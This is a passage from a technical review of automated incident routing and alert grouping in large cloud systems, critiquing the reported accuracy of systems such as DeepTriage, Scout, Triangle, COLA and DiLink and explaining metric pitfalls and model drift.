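The paper's abstract gives a range of 76.3% to 91.3% for "highly impacted incidents", but the results section gives 71.49% to 91.15%. The abstract leaves out the lowest-scoring group. The test incidents came from just three days, and that group made up only 0.03% of them, so its score is the least reliable.

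DeepTriage does worse on the incidents that people find hard to route. In 2019, Chen and colleagues found the same with six older methods developed for assigning software bugs to programmers. On ten Microsoft services, the top suggestion of the best method, a neural network, was the right team for 71% of all incidents, but for only 52% of those that people had initially sent to the wrong team. A router could save the most time on incidents that people misroute, so its accuracy on those matters more than its overall accuracy.

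Those tests also show that a good list of five teams doesn't justify automatic routing. The neural network had the right team in its top five for 85% of incidents, so an engineer who can recognise the right team in a list would find it that often. A program that always acted on the first suggestion would misroute 29% of incidents. The gap was wider for another of the six methods, which had the right team in its top five for 78% of incidents but in first place for only 51%.

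DeepTriage has the same weakness. Pham and colleagues designed it to get the right team onto its list of suggestions, and they describe the performance of its first suggestion as "modest". Taking the highest score from any model suits that aim, but it also lets one overconfident model put a wrong team at the top. They write that with automatic routing "no human will intervene and correct the choice".

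Some Azure teams route incidents automatically, but they apply their own hand-written rules first and use DeepTriage's top suggestion only when no rule fits. Pham and colleagues report an accuracy above 90% for this combination, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the model is on the incidents it routes. For example, if rules routed 80% of incidents with 99% accuracy and the model routed the rest with 60% accuracy, the combined accuracy would be 91%.

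DeepTriage can also get worse without reporting an error. It returns a list of suggested teams if at least one of its 16 models responds. If all the models that would have named the right team are down, the engineer still sees suggestions, and the ranking itself doesn't show that any models are missing. Pham and colleagues accept this risk because many models rarely fail at once.

Usage figures also don't measure how good DeepTriage's suggestions are. Junior engineers said that it helped them find the right team. Senior engineers used it just as often but were less enthusiastic. Many of them already knew where the incident should go and used DeepTriage because clicking on a suggestion was quicker than finding the team in the menus.

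### One gatekeeper for each team

Gao and colleagues proposed a separate program for each team, called a Scout, that decides only whether that team is responsible for an incident, rather than one model that chooses among thousands of teams. A team can build its Scout without waiting for the others and needs to update it only for changes to its own equipment. The researchers built the first Scout for Azure's physical network team, which received one in ten misrouted incidents.

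The Scout first searches the incident's text for the names of servers, switches and clusters (groups of machines). If it finds none, the incident goes through the existing routing process. Otherwise, a small model called a selector, trained on the wording of past incidents, classifies the type of incident as familiar or unfamiliar. The Scout then gathers monitoring data on the named components from the previous two hours, including packet losses, temperatures and restarts.

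For familiar incidents, the Scout uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest receives summary figures, such as the average and maximum of each measurement, and has learned from past incidents which patterns mean the network is at fault.

A random forest does badly on new or rare incidents because it has few examples to learn from. For these, the Scout uses change-point detection, which looks for moments when a measurement shifts from one steady pattern to another. This assumes that measurements from a team's equipment usually shift at about the time the equipment causes an incident. If an incident names only a few devices, the Scout assigns it to the network team after finding a single shift or error. If it names a whole cluster, where harmless shifts are common, the Scout uses a second random forest to check whether the shifts look like a failure.

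In the main test, the Scout did considerably better than the existing process, which combined people's experience, written procedures and a text-based recommendation system:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process | 87.2% | 91.9% | 0.89 |
| Scout | 97.5% | 97.7% | 0.98 |

Out of 1,000 incidents that belonged to the network team, the existing process would miss 81 and the Scout 23. (The paper's introduction claims at least 98% for both precision and recall, slightly more than the test found.)

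The test was easier than real use in two ways. The researchers left out incidents that named no component, which the Scout can't handle. They also split the incidents randomly into training and test data, so the model could train on incidents that happened after those it was tested on. They also tested the Scout on later incidents, retraining it every ten days, but report only that its F1 score stayed above 0.9. In production the Scout only makes suggestions, so all of these figures describe what would have happened if engineers had followed them.

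The Scout missed incidents that belonged to the network team for four reasons, listed here from most to least common:

- The problem was brief, so the equipment looked healthy in the monitoring data.
- None of the monitoring data covered the fault. In one case, a switch had the wrong settings for handing out network addresses, which no monitor checked.
- The faulty component wasn't named in the incident, and the Scout didn't find it among the dependencies of those that were.
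- The incident named so many components that the faulty one barely affected the averages.

The most common reason is that a fault that clears by itself leaves little evidence that it was real. Suppressing transient alerts has a similar problem.

The Scout also sometimes attributed other teams' incidents to its own team. This happened when a network fault and an unrelated fault affected the same components at the same time. In one case, the load balancer failed in a cluster that also had a network problem. The network data showed a fault, but the incident was about the load balancer failure.

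Incidents reported by customers were especially difficult because customers often leave out necessary details, which the first teams to investigate usually add. Gao and colleagues found that the Scout worked best on these incidents after at least two teams had looked at them, so some of the time an incident spends with the "wrong" teams is useful.

### How the network team's Scout aged

The researchers followed the Scout long enough to see several ways it could get worse. During one October and November, a new type of incident kept recurring, and the model consistently misclassified it at first. The selector and the change-point detector were meant for unfamiliar incidents, but they didn't prevent this. Frequently retrained versions of the Scout soon learned to classify the new type correctly, while those retrained less often kept getting it wrong.

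The Scout also depends on monitoring systems that can fail or be permanently switched off. To test the effect of losing them, Gao and colleagues removed about 30% of the monitoring systems from the training data. The F1 score fell by 1% when they removed systems at random, and by less than 8% when they removed the most useful ones first. But they retrained the model after each removal, which isn't possible when a monitoring system fails during an incident.

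In that situation, the production software replaces each missing value with its average from the training data, and the Scout gives an answer as usual. Suppose a broken switch also cuts off the system that measures packet losses. The model would then receive an average figure just when the real losses were highest, and might classify the incident as not the network team's responsibility. The answer would look normal to the engineers, even though it was based partly on substituted averages.

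Wrong labels caused slower damage. Each incident was labeled with the team that owned it when it was resolved, but engineers sometimes solve a problem without officially transferring the incident to their own team. If the network team repairs a fault while the incident still belongs to the storage team, the label names the storage team, and the Scout's correct choice of the network team counts as a mistake.

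The researchers had found it useful to give past mistakes extra weight when retraining the model. This also gave extra weight to correct answers wrongly recorded as mistakes, so the model learned more from those false labels than from ordinary true ones. If the test data contain the same kind of false label, the model's measured accuracy can rise while its real decisions get worse. Gao and colleagues suggest checking the incident's text, which often shows who really found the cause.

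Over two years, the Scout's accuracy also fell to 50% during a few weeks, despite frequent retraining. Most Azure incidents don't belong to the network team, so a program that always answered "no" would probably have done better in those weeks. The researchers attribute the drop to concept drift, a change in the relationship between the data and the right answer.

Engineers could overrule the Scout, but they didn't always know when to distrust it. Each suggestion came with a confidence score, a list of known weaknesses and advice to ignore answers that scored below 0.8. Gao and colleagues found that engineers didn't read this text and complained about mistakes the Scout had made with a confidence of around 0.5. Engineers also lost faith in the Scout when it got an obvious case wrong. Most incidents raised by the network team's own monitors were obvious, so the researchers stopped running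 them through the Scout.

### Wrong assignments that leave no record

When a team passes on a misrouted incident, it leaves a record of the transfer, but the wrong team may instead close the incident. The symptom may have disappeared by the time an engineer looks, or the team may work around the fault without fixing its cause. The record then shows one assignment and no transfers, as it would if the routing had been correct.

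The reassignment rate is an unreliable measure of a routing model because teams sometimes close misrouted incidents instead of passing them on. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 incidents in one quarter and misroutes 100 of them. The teams that receive these pass on 80 and close 20, so the reassignment rate is 8%. In the next quarter, the company misroutes 150 out of 1,000, but its teams are busier and pass on only 60. The reassignment rate falls to 6%, although the number of misrouted incidents has risen by 50%.

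The rate can also make routing look worse than it is, because it includes some transfers that even a perfect model wouldn't remove. Pham and colleagues point out that some Azure teams have no direct contact with customers and deliberately send incidents through a team that does.

Some teams at Microsoft also mitigate incidents that aren't their responsibility as a matter of policy. DeepTriage labeled each incident with the first team to mitigate it, so the model learned to send similar incidents to that team again, and tests based on the same labels would count this as correct. Microsoft has since added a field where the team that mitigated an incident can name the team that was responsible, which distinguishes the two if people fill it in correctly.

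Another problem with gatekeepers is that all of them may turn an incident away. According to Gao and colleagues, this can happen if the right team's Scout makes a mistake or if that team has no Scout. A program that coordinates the Scouts then has nowhere to send the incident. If it leaves the incident in a queue that nobody checks, no team receives it, so no team will complain that it was sent to them by mistake.

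Several gatekeepers can also accept the same incident, and this becomes more likely as the number of gatekeepers grows. Suppose 100 teams each have a gatekeeper that wrongly accepts 1% of other teams' incidents, and these mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one wrong team accepts a given incident is 1 − 0.99^99, or about 63%. People will at least notice this problem, because more than one team has the same incident.

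### Incidents in generative-AI services

Incidents in new services are hard to route because the services have little history. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, between June 2020 and February 2024. Almost 46% of these services were still in development or preview. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with only 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services, where automatic monitors found the rest.

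Monitors make routing easier, partly because they put the name of the affected service in the incident's title. Microsoft had to reassign 9.3% of the generative-AI incidents that monitors raised, compared with 14.3% of those that people reported.

The large share of human reports seems to have only a small effect on reassignment, though Chen and colleagues link the two. At these rates, about 11.2% of all generative-AI incidents needed reassignment. If people had reported only 13.7% of the incidents, as in the other services, about 10.0% would have needed it. More monitoring would therefore have prevented only about one reassignment per hundred incidents, assuming that the rates for each group stayed the same.

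Generative-AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as others, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. (The paper elsewhere gives the ratio as 1.83.) Misrouting can't explain much of this if only about one incident in nine went to the wrong team. A more likely explanation is that the causes are hard to tell apart. When an AI model starts to produce gibberish, the cause may be a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a bug in the code or a mistake by the customer. A routing model given only the complaint can't distinguish these causes, which different teams would have to deal with.

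### LLM agents that negotiate over incidents

Recent systems use LLMs to consider more information before choosing a team. *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) criticises hand-written routing rules because people have to keep updating them, and notes that the leading alternatives rely mainly on text. *Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which LLM agents also look up monitoring data and then vote on where to send an incident.

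One agent rewrites the incident in the vocabulary of the teams' own documents and identifies the failure's location, its symptoms and the skills needed to repair it. A second agent then lists candidate teams, taking some from similar past incidents and others from the documents that describe each team's work. Each candidate team has its own agent, which searches that team's logs for evidence and shares a summary with the others. The agents then vote, and a team that wins more than half of the votes gets the incident. If no team does, the system revises the list and tries again.

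Yu and colleagues report that Triangle reached an accuracy of up to 97% and cut the time until the right team started work by up to 91%. Both figures are best results, not averages. In tests on past data, Triangle's accuracy was 26% to 42% higher, in relative terms, than that of DeepCT, an earlier Microsoft method. Its accuracy reached up to 91.7% at the fifth "hop", or transfer, but a router saves the most time when it gets the first assignment right, so accuracy at the fifth hop is a poor measure of its main benefit. On a public collection of software bug reports, Triangle's accuracy was 63.2%, still higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

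The vote can still send an incident to the wrong team. The agents can vote only for teams on the current list, so if the right team isn't on it, they may agree on a wrong one, and the process ends there. They also all read the same rewritten incident and evidence. If the rewriting drops an important detail, every agent lacks it, and a large majority is then no sign that the choice is right.

When a team's responsibilities change, Triangle doesn't need retraining. Someone only has to update the team's documentation, which is an advantage over a model that needs months of new examples. But if nobody updates the documentation, the agent keeps voting according to the team's old responsibilities, and no error appears.

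Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes a simpler version, in use on Azure since mid-2024. It resembles the Scouts, with one LLM agent per team that accepts or rejects each incoming incident based on past incidents and the team's troubleshooting guides. By January 2025, six teams were using it and more than 15 others were preparing to. Microsoft says the agents are 90% accurate and that one team's time to mitigation fell by 38%, but it doesn't give the change for the other five.

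Here too, an accuracy of 90% is hard to interpret without the base rate. In the generative-AI services, more than 90% of monitor-raised incidents went to the right team on the first attempt. In a team with a similar record, an agent that accepted every incident would also be about 90% accurate but would never catch a misrouted one.

If the agent accepts an incident by mistake, an engineer reviews it and can notice that it belongs elsewhere. The system may also leave a rejected incident in the queue for an engineer, but it may instead return it to the previous team or send it to one named in a troubleshooting guide, so a wrongly rejected incident can leave the right team before any engineer there has seen it.

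Other researchers want to find the faulty component directly instead of choosing a team first. *TrioXpert*, a system from 2025, uses three LLM agents, one each for numerical data, text and the incident as a whole, to detect a failure, triage it and locate its cause. Gao and colleagues had argued against starting with the cause, because the tools for finding it were tied to particular applications and hard to extend to a whole data centre. LLMs may make that less of an obstacle, since they can read many kinds of data. But a system that finds the right component still needs an accurate record of which team is responsible for it. One Azure engineer who used DeepTriage complained that teams reorganised so often that finding the right one had become "a challenge".

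## Grouping alerts that share a cause

In January 2023, the voltage of a solid-state drive in a cloud provider's storage server dropped too low. Read and write operations stalled, and a process that managed the storage failed. Monitors then reported an unhealthy storage node and an abnormal storage cluster. Finally, an application made fewer successful connections to Redis, a fast data store. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*, use this case to explain why grouping is difficult. The voltage drop caused all six alerts they list, but the alerts came from different layers of the system and their titles have little in common.

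A grouping model can wrongly merge alerts with different causes into one incident, so that a fault may have no incident of its own and possibly nobody working on it. It can also wrongly split alerts with one cause over several incidents, and engineers may then do the same work twice.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most grouping methods use closeness in time, because alerts from one failure usually arrive within minutes of each other. But unrelated faults can also coincide. If a set of services has two unrelated faults a day on average, at random times, the chance that another fault begins within five minutes of a given one is 0.7%. The chance is 8% within an hour and 39% within six hours. With ten times as many faults, it reaches 8% within six minutes.

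Karner, Landauer and colleagues (2026) report in *AlertBERT* that their learned method grouped security alerts more accurately than time-based methods did when tested on generated data with several simultaneous cyberattacks. Time is still useful for limiting which alerts are linked. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) links alerts that share a property such as a host name or user name, but cuts every link that spans too long an interval. Without this limit, the links would form a single graph that never stops growing.

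A dependency map records which services rely on which others. If a database fails, alerts from the services that use it probably belong together. But suppose a team moved its payment service to a new database last week and nobody updated the map. The model may then merge an unrelated payment alert into the incident if the old database fails, or leave out a related one if the new database fails.

Alert text is easy to compare. PagerDuty's *Training Intelligent Alert Grouping* explains that the feature relies on titles, and ServiceNow automatically groups alerts that have the same type of component and the same metric name. But monitoring tools write titles from templates, so "Disk usage above 90% on server A" and "Disk usage above 90% on server B" are almost identical even if the two disks filled up for unrelated reasons.

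Past co-occurrence means that two alerts have often fired together before. It can connect alerts with different wording, but only if there is a record of them firing together. Kuang and colleagues point out that the last two alerts in the storage failure, about the abnormal cluster and the lost connections, are rare because they usually indicate more severe problems. Co-occurrence is therefore least reliable for some of the worst failures, because their alerts have little history.

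Commercial products combine several kinds of evidence when grouping alerts. PagerDuty's *Global Alert Grouping* lists similar alert titles, past co-occurrence and earlier merges by users as evidence. The software shows the reason for each grouping in the incident's timeline, so a responder can see when a doubtful merge was based only on similar titles.

### How COLA decides whether two alerts belong together

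Kuang and colleagues built a system called COLA that uses all four kinds of evidence. They developed it for a large cloud platform that they call "Cloud X", and several of them work at Huawei Cloud. COLA examines alerts in pairs:

1. It separates the alerts by region, because the provider's regions run as isolated systems.
2. It divides each region's alerts into ten-minute windows, with a new window starting every five minutes. Two alerts less than five minutes apart always share a window, and two alerts more than ten minutes apart never do.
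3. It calculates how often the two alerts have shared a window in the past.
4. It calculates how far apart they are on a map of services, which it builds from earlier failures.
5. It combines these two results into a score. If the score is positive, COLA treats the alerts as related.
6. It sends the remaining pairs to an LLM, which reads the operating procedures for both alerts and decides whether they have the same cause.

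Grouping each region's alerts separately saves work, but a fault in something several regions share, such as a login service, would produce a separate group in each region.

For two alerts A and B, the co-occurrence measure is a conditional probability:

P(B | A) = windows containing both A and B / windows containing A

COLA also calculates P(A | B) and uses the larger of the two. It then subtracts the map distance D, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

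score = max{P(A | B), P(B | A)} − 3.5 × D

The researchers chose the weight of 3.5 by testing values from 0 to 10. A probability can't exceed 1, so a pair with a distance above 1/3.5, or about 0.29, can't get a positive score even if the two alerts always fire together. The LLM has to judge all such pairs.

Some alerts fire regularly as reminders and so coincide with almost every other alert. To filter out these coincidental pairs, COLA divides the number of windows that contain both alerts by the number that contain at least one, and removes pairs with a low ratio. This could also remove a real link between a rare alert and a common one. In an invented example, an "abnormal cluster" alert appears in 10 windows, a "slow disk" alert in 2,000, and both together in 9. The disk alert appears in 90% of the windows that contain the cluster alert, but the pair's ratio is only 9/2,001, or 0.45%.

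The LLM relies mainly on each alert's standard operating procedure (SOP), a three- or four-page document that covers possible causes, effects on the system and repair steps. It summarises each SOP, then compares the summaries. In one version of COLA, the LLM's instructions include examples of a related pair and an unrelated pair, along with a few rules. Under one rule, two alerts are related if their repair steps are roughly the same. This can wrongly merge alerts, since the procedure for a full disk is the same whichever program filled it. In the other version, the researchers fine-tuned the LLM by training it further on labelled past alerts.

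### COLA's results

The researchers collected about 500,000 alerts and 3,000 SOPs from more than 60 services in 14 regions, covering January to June 2023. They used the first five months to develop COLA and June to test it. The table gives F1 scores on their three datasets. LiDAR is an earlier method that combines text with a map of components, and iPACK relies on co-occurrence.

| Method | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
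|---|---|---|---|
| iPACK | 0.661 | 0.621 | 0.633 |
| LiDAR | 0.568 | 0.632 | 0.662 |
| COLA, LLM not fine-tuned | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.645 |
| COLA, LLM fine-tuned | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.901 |
| Fine-tuned COLA without co-occurrence | 0.550 | 0.551 | 0.563 |
| Fine-tuned COLA without the service map | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| COLA without the LLM | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.638 |

COLA's scores of 0.901 to 0.930 depend on fine-tuning. Without it, using only the SOPs, examples and rules, COLA barely beat the older methods on two datasets and lost to LiDAR on the third. Kuang and colleagues suggest that their in-house LLM may have been too small, so a current model might need less training. They also warn that their small number of labeled examples creates a risk of overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. A test on the single month after training can't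 rule this out.

The service map contributed little. Kuang and colleagues explain that it gives a connection seen once the same weight as one seen many times, and that it can't cover new services.

A grouping method can also fail when the alerts lack a field it needs. OAS, an older method, scored only about 0.47 to 0.52, partly because Cloud X's alerts had no field for alert type or template. Yu and colleagues, who developed AlertGuardian, similarly criticise earlier methods for assuming that every alert has the same fields.

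COLA is also slow, averaging 7.4 seconds per pair of alerts. Comparing all 4,950 pairs among 100 alerts one after another would take about ten hours, so a live system would have to run many comparisons at once or reuse earlier answers.

Kuang and colleagues had used COLA on Cloud X for four months when they wrote their paper. Engineers there had previously grouped alerts by reading and discussing them, which was slow because each engineer mainly knew one component. COLA shows them a cluster of alerts with the alert titles, the SOPs and the LLM's answer for each link. The engineers found these explanations more acceptable than a bare yes or no. Engineers who read the explanations can also challenge a wrong merge more easily. The researchers report positive feedback, but not the number of wrong merges in production or the time saved.

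### Linking incidents through a dependency map

*Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (Ghosh, Grover and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger benefit from using a dependency map. Its system, DiLink, links whole incidents at Microsoft rather than single alerts, and covers 610 services behind products such as Exchange, Outlook, Skype and Teams. In one example, a calendar fault in Skype and Teams led to a drop in directory availability in Exchange. The two incident titles look unrelated, so comparing their text would probably miss the link.

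DiLink's map has more than 5,500 connections, taken from records of shared resources and network lookups and from links that engineers made between past incidents. DiLink represents each incident as two vectors, or lists of numbers. It computes one from the incident's text and the other from the part of the map within three steps of the affected service.

Joining the text and map vectors directly gave an F1 score of 0.803, worse than the 0.825 for text alone. The vectors came from separately built parts of the model, so their dimensions didn't correspond. DiLink therefore rotates the text vectors before joining them. S is a table of text vectors and G is a table of map vectors, each with one row per incident. DiLink computes M = SᵀG and finds the orthogonal matrix R closest to M. Multiplying S by R rotates all the text vectors together to match the map vectors better, without changing the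 distances between them.

A neural network then learns to place related incidents close together. It trains on more than a million sets of three: an incident, a related one and an unrelated one. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

loss = max(distance to related − distance to unrelated + margin, 0)

The loss is zero once the unrelated incident is farther away than the related one by at least the margin. In the test, the best version of DiLink reached an F1 of 0.963, compared with 0.834 for LiDAR. The largest gain over the text-only model was for incidents within the same service, where F1 rose from 0.736 to 0.978. The text-only model had found almost all the related pairs there, but only 59% of the pairs it linked were related. For incidents from different product groups, recall improved most, rising from 67.2% to 95.5%.

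When the researchers removed every connection from the map, DiLink did no better than the text-only method. Maps with only some connections missing also gave worse results than the full map. An outdated map is a harder case because it also contains connections that no longer exist.

COLA may have gained so little because its map drew only on past failures, while DiLink's also drew on records of how services are connected now. But the two teams worked with different data, and COLA's LLM could get some of the same information from the SOPs.

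DiLink's precision of 96.8% would probably be much lower in daily use. The test had equal numbers of related and unrelated incident pairs, so that precision and a recall of 95.9% imply that DiLink wrongly linked about 3.2% of the unrelated pairs. In production, it compares each new incident with all the incidents from the previous four hours. If there are 100 of these and only one is related, DiLink would suggest an average of about 0.96 correct links and 3.1 wrong ones, for a precision of about 23%.

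The labels are also uncertain because busy engineers don't record every link, so some of the "unrelated" pairs may have been related. Ghosh and colleagues chose the four-hour limit because 90% of the linked pairs in their records were at most four hours apart, so DiLink would never compare the other 10%.

However, DiLink only suggests links, which engineers can accept or reject. Microsoft was about to introduce it when the paper appeared, with suggestions sent by email, by chatbot and in the incident's discussion. A wrong suggestion wastes a little of the engineers' time, but both incidents stay open and keep their own notifications.

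### Alert floods and silent devices

More recent research deals with failures too large for comparing alerts in pairs. *SkyNet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure at Alibaba Cloud in which half the cables at a data centre's internet entry point broke. More than 10,000 alerts fired within minutes. An early alert had reported congestion, which was causing the data loss, but the operators didn't notice it among the others. They isolated healthy devices, then suspected damaged cables, and took several hours to limit the harm.

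SkyNet collects alerts from many monitoring tools and groups them by time and by position in a tree of locations. Within each group, it sorts the alerts by type, so operators can still see a single congestion alert when there are thousands of alerts about lost data. Operators told the researchers that the types of alerts matter more to them than the number of each, and they can usually diagnose a fault quickly from about 20 alerts or fewer. The researchers decided against using an LLM partly because the network's system logs alone produce about 10 million entries every 15 minutes.

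Yang and colleagues say that SkyNet ran for a year and a half without missing a failure. This is encouraging, but severe failures are so rare that the system has had few hard tests. The paper is also inconsistent about the benefit. According to the abstract, SkyNet shortened response times for over 80% of network failures, but according to the introduction, the average response time for severe failures fell by 80%.

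Even a perfect group of alerts may not include the component that failed. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) simulates alarm storms in telecom networks and tests whether different methods can identify the device responsible. In the simulated power failures, the responsible device sent no alarm. Two methods that traced connections on the network map from the alarmed devices identified it in 100% and 83% of cases. The fixed rules, the statistical models and an LLM never did, even when the LLM could query the map ten times. A simulation can supply a perfect map, but a real operator may not have one.

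These studies don't establish which method is best, because they use different data and some measure different tasks. Ghosh and colleagues note that no public dataset combines incident records with a map of service dependencies.

### Why a good pairwise score can hide an incident

Kuang and colleagues scored every method by pairs of alerts, a common way to test grouping. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs grouped by the model that belong together, and pairwise recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the model grouped.

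In an invented example, a storage failure sets off 40 alerts and an unrelated fault in the payment system sets off one. A model puts all 41 into one incident, so nobody gets a notification about the payment fault. The grouping still scores well. It contains 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 pairs of alerts, of which 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 share a cause. Precision is 780/820, or 95.1%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 0.975.

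A second model keeps the payment alert separate and splits the storage alerts into two groups of 20. Each group contains 190 pairs, so the model finds 380 of the 780 correct pairs. Its recall is 48.7% and its F1 is 0.655, although the only harm is that two people may investigate the same storage failure.

| | One group of 41 | Groups of 20, 20 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 95.1% | 100% |
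| Pairwise recall | 100% | 48.7% |
| F1 score | 0.975 | 0.655 |
| Incidents with their own notification | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Notifications sent | 1 | 3 |

A hidden incident lowers the score less in a larger group. If a group contains n related alerts and one unrelated alert, its pairwise precision is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is about 99% for 200 related storage alerts. Counting single alerts instead of pairs doesn't solve the problem. In a group of 41 alerts with one unrelated alert, 40 of them, or 97.6%, are still in the right group.

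COLA's pairwise precision ranged from 89.2% to 92.1%. The incorrectly grouped pairs of alerts could come from a few large merges or many small ones, so the number of hidden incidents can't be calculated from precision.

A low error rate on pairs of alerts can also lead to large unrelated groups being merged, if the software joins two groups whenever it finds a single link between them. Suppose two unrelated incidents have 20 alerts each, and a model wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs, independently of one another. With 400 possible pairs between the incidents, the chance of at least one false link, and therefore a merge, is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. Requiring several links, or a link between every pair, reduces this risk but more often separates alerts that share a cause.

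A better main measure is the share of distinct incidents that get their own notification, counting an incident only if one of its alerts opened a group. PagerDuty, for example, notifies people when it creates an incident and gives it the title of the alert that triggered it. If the payment alert had arrived first, the 40 storage alerts would have joined an incident with a payment title, and the storage failure would have been hidden instead.

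A model that never grouped anything would score 100% on this measure, so a team also needs to track the number of notifications per incident. The team should report critical incidents separately and measure how long each incident waited for its own notification. These measurements require people to read a sample of the groups, including resolved ones, and work out how many faults each contained. An unusual change in group sizes can suggest where to look.

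Wrongly splitting a group of related alerts can do more harm than just duplicating work if people need to see the whole pattern. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *An Agentic AI Flow for Alert Correlation in Enterprise Networks* that a Microsoft security service often breaks an attack on several users into disconnected incidents. An analyst may then see several minor problems instead of one serious attack. Links between incidents, like those DiLink suggests, could reveal the pattern without removing any notifications.

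### How an open incident absorbs later alerts

A wrong merge can also happen long after an incident began. PagerDuty's *Time-Based Alert Grouping* gives an example of a shopping-cart service with a one-hour window. An alert opens an incident at 10:00, and a responder acknowledges it at 10:07. Another alert at 10:55 joins that incident if it is still open, but opens a new one if the responder resolved the first at 10:45. Whether the 10:55 alert triggers a new notification therefore depends on how quickly the responder resolved the first incident.

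In the slower case, the window ends at 11:00, so an alert at 11:10 opens a new incident. But customers can also choose a window that lasts "until incident is resolved". Every later alert on that service then joins the open incident. Suppose an engineer acknowledges a minor fault on Friday evening and leaves it for Monday. If the whole service fails on Saturday, the new alerts go into Friday's incident.

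Two PagerDuty features limit the damage. A customer can set an acknowledgement timeout, after which PagerDuty notifies the responder again. Each incident can also hold only 1,000 alerts, so the next alert opens a new incident. However, a serious fault may produce far fewer alerts than that.

By default, an incident collects alerts from a single service, according to PagerDuty's *Alert Grouping*. Customers can extend grouping to several services, which helps with failures that spread but also raises the risk of adding unrelated alerts to an open incident. The incident's page shows which grouping method is active and when grouping will stop, so a responder can check whether an old incident is still collecting alerts.

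Silencing can have a similar effect. Grafana Labs' *Configure alert grouping* warns that if someone silences a group "forever" and the connected monitoring tool can't resolve it automatically, the group can stay open and absorb matching alerts indefinitely. Those alerts produce no notifications. Grafana Labs recommends setting time limits on silences and regularly reviewing any without one.

### Closing a group while a fault continues

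Closing a group can also close alerts about faults that nobody has fixed. In ServiceNow, a group has a primary alert and secondary alerts. ServiceNow's *Rule-based alert grouping* describes a setting for manual and rule-based groups that keeps the secondary alerts open when the primary alert closes. If an administrator hasn't selected this setting, closing the primary alert closes all the secondary alerts too.

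This can happen without a human decision. ServiceNow's *Close an alert* explains that a recovery signal from a monitoring tool can close an alert automatically, and that closing an alert by default also closes any related open incident. In the invented storage example, a signal that storage had recovered could therefore also close the payment alert, along with its incident if it had one.

In a post on ServiceNow's forum, *Prevent Primary Alert from closure untill all secondary alerts are closed first*, raju51 (2025) wrote that an automatic rule could close a primary alert while a secondary alert was still open, and that the secondary alert would then close too. The user's client wanted the primary alert to stay open until all the secondary alerts had closed. This is a single post, but it agrees with the documentation.

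ServiceNow handles linked incidents differently from linked alerts. According to ServiceNow's *Synchronization between a parent and a child incident*, resolving the parent incident also resolves its child incidents, but closing the parent doesn't close them. The person who reported a child incident, or an automatic closure setting, has to close it. The dangerous step for incidents is therefore resolving the parent. (Major incidents are an exception, because their children don't change state automatically.)

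When the parent is resolved, the software also copies the parent's resolution notes into the child's activity log. After a wrong merge, the payment incident's log would describe a storage repair. A model later trained with these notes as labels could learn to group the two faults.

Microsoft's *How to Set Parent Incident Options* describes a simple safeguard in an older product, System Center 2012. A setting prompts the analyst to decide what to do with the child incidents before it resolves them. This works only if the analyst checks each child incident rather than accepting them all.

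Undoing a wrong merge takes some work even if someone notices it. In PagerDuty, merging two incidents resolves one of them, and users can't move alerts back into a resolved incident. They have to create a new incident and move the alerts there. If nobody notices the wrong merge, operators get a new notification only if the monitoring tool sends another alert. A tool that reports only changes of state may send nothing more about a component that has already failed.

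## Why a triage model gets worse after deployment

A triage model learns from a company's past alerts, but the company keeps changing its systems after the training data is collected. Engineers release software, move services and rewrite alert rules, and customers use the systems in new ways. Drift is a change after training in the data, or in what the data mean, that can make the model's decisions worse, even if the model itself hasn't changed since it passed its tests at launch.

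### Inputs, frequency and meaning

Let X be everything the model receives about an alert, such as its title, the name of the service and recent measurements. Let Y be the right answer, which for suppression is whether the alert is actionable. The joint probability P(X, Y) describes how often each kind of alert occurs together with each answer, and it has two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

P(X) is how often alerts that look like X arrive. P(Y | X) is the chance that such an alert is actionable, which the model is trained to estimate.

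In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a shop's traffic might triple, and its database alerts might start to show 900 open connections instead of 300. A database with 900 connections always needed attention, but the model has seen too few such alerts to learn this.

In label shift, the frequency of actionable alerts changes, while actionable and harmless alerts each look the same as before. Suppose a batch of disks reaches the end of its life, and the share of disk alerts that need action rises from 0.5% to 2%. The odds for every disk alert then rise by the same factor:

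new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

The factor here is about 4.1, so an alert that the model scores at 0.1% now has a true chance of about 0.4%. If the team hides alerts that score below 0.2%, the model hides this one when it should notify someone.

In concept drift, the same alert comes to mean something different, so P(Y | X) changes. Suppose an alert titled "Disk nearly full" fires at 80%, and a nightly clean-up almost always solves the problem, so engineers raise the threshold to 95%. The title stays the same, but most of the alerts that still fire now need action. A model whose only inputs are the title and the service will keep hiding them.

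These categories overlap. In the ageing-disk example, the higher frequency also raised the chance that a given alert is actionable, which is a change in P(Y | X). Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. *Matchmaker* (Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reserves "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and answers. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also uses it for a change in the distribution of the data.

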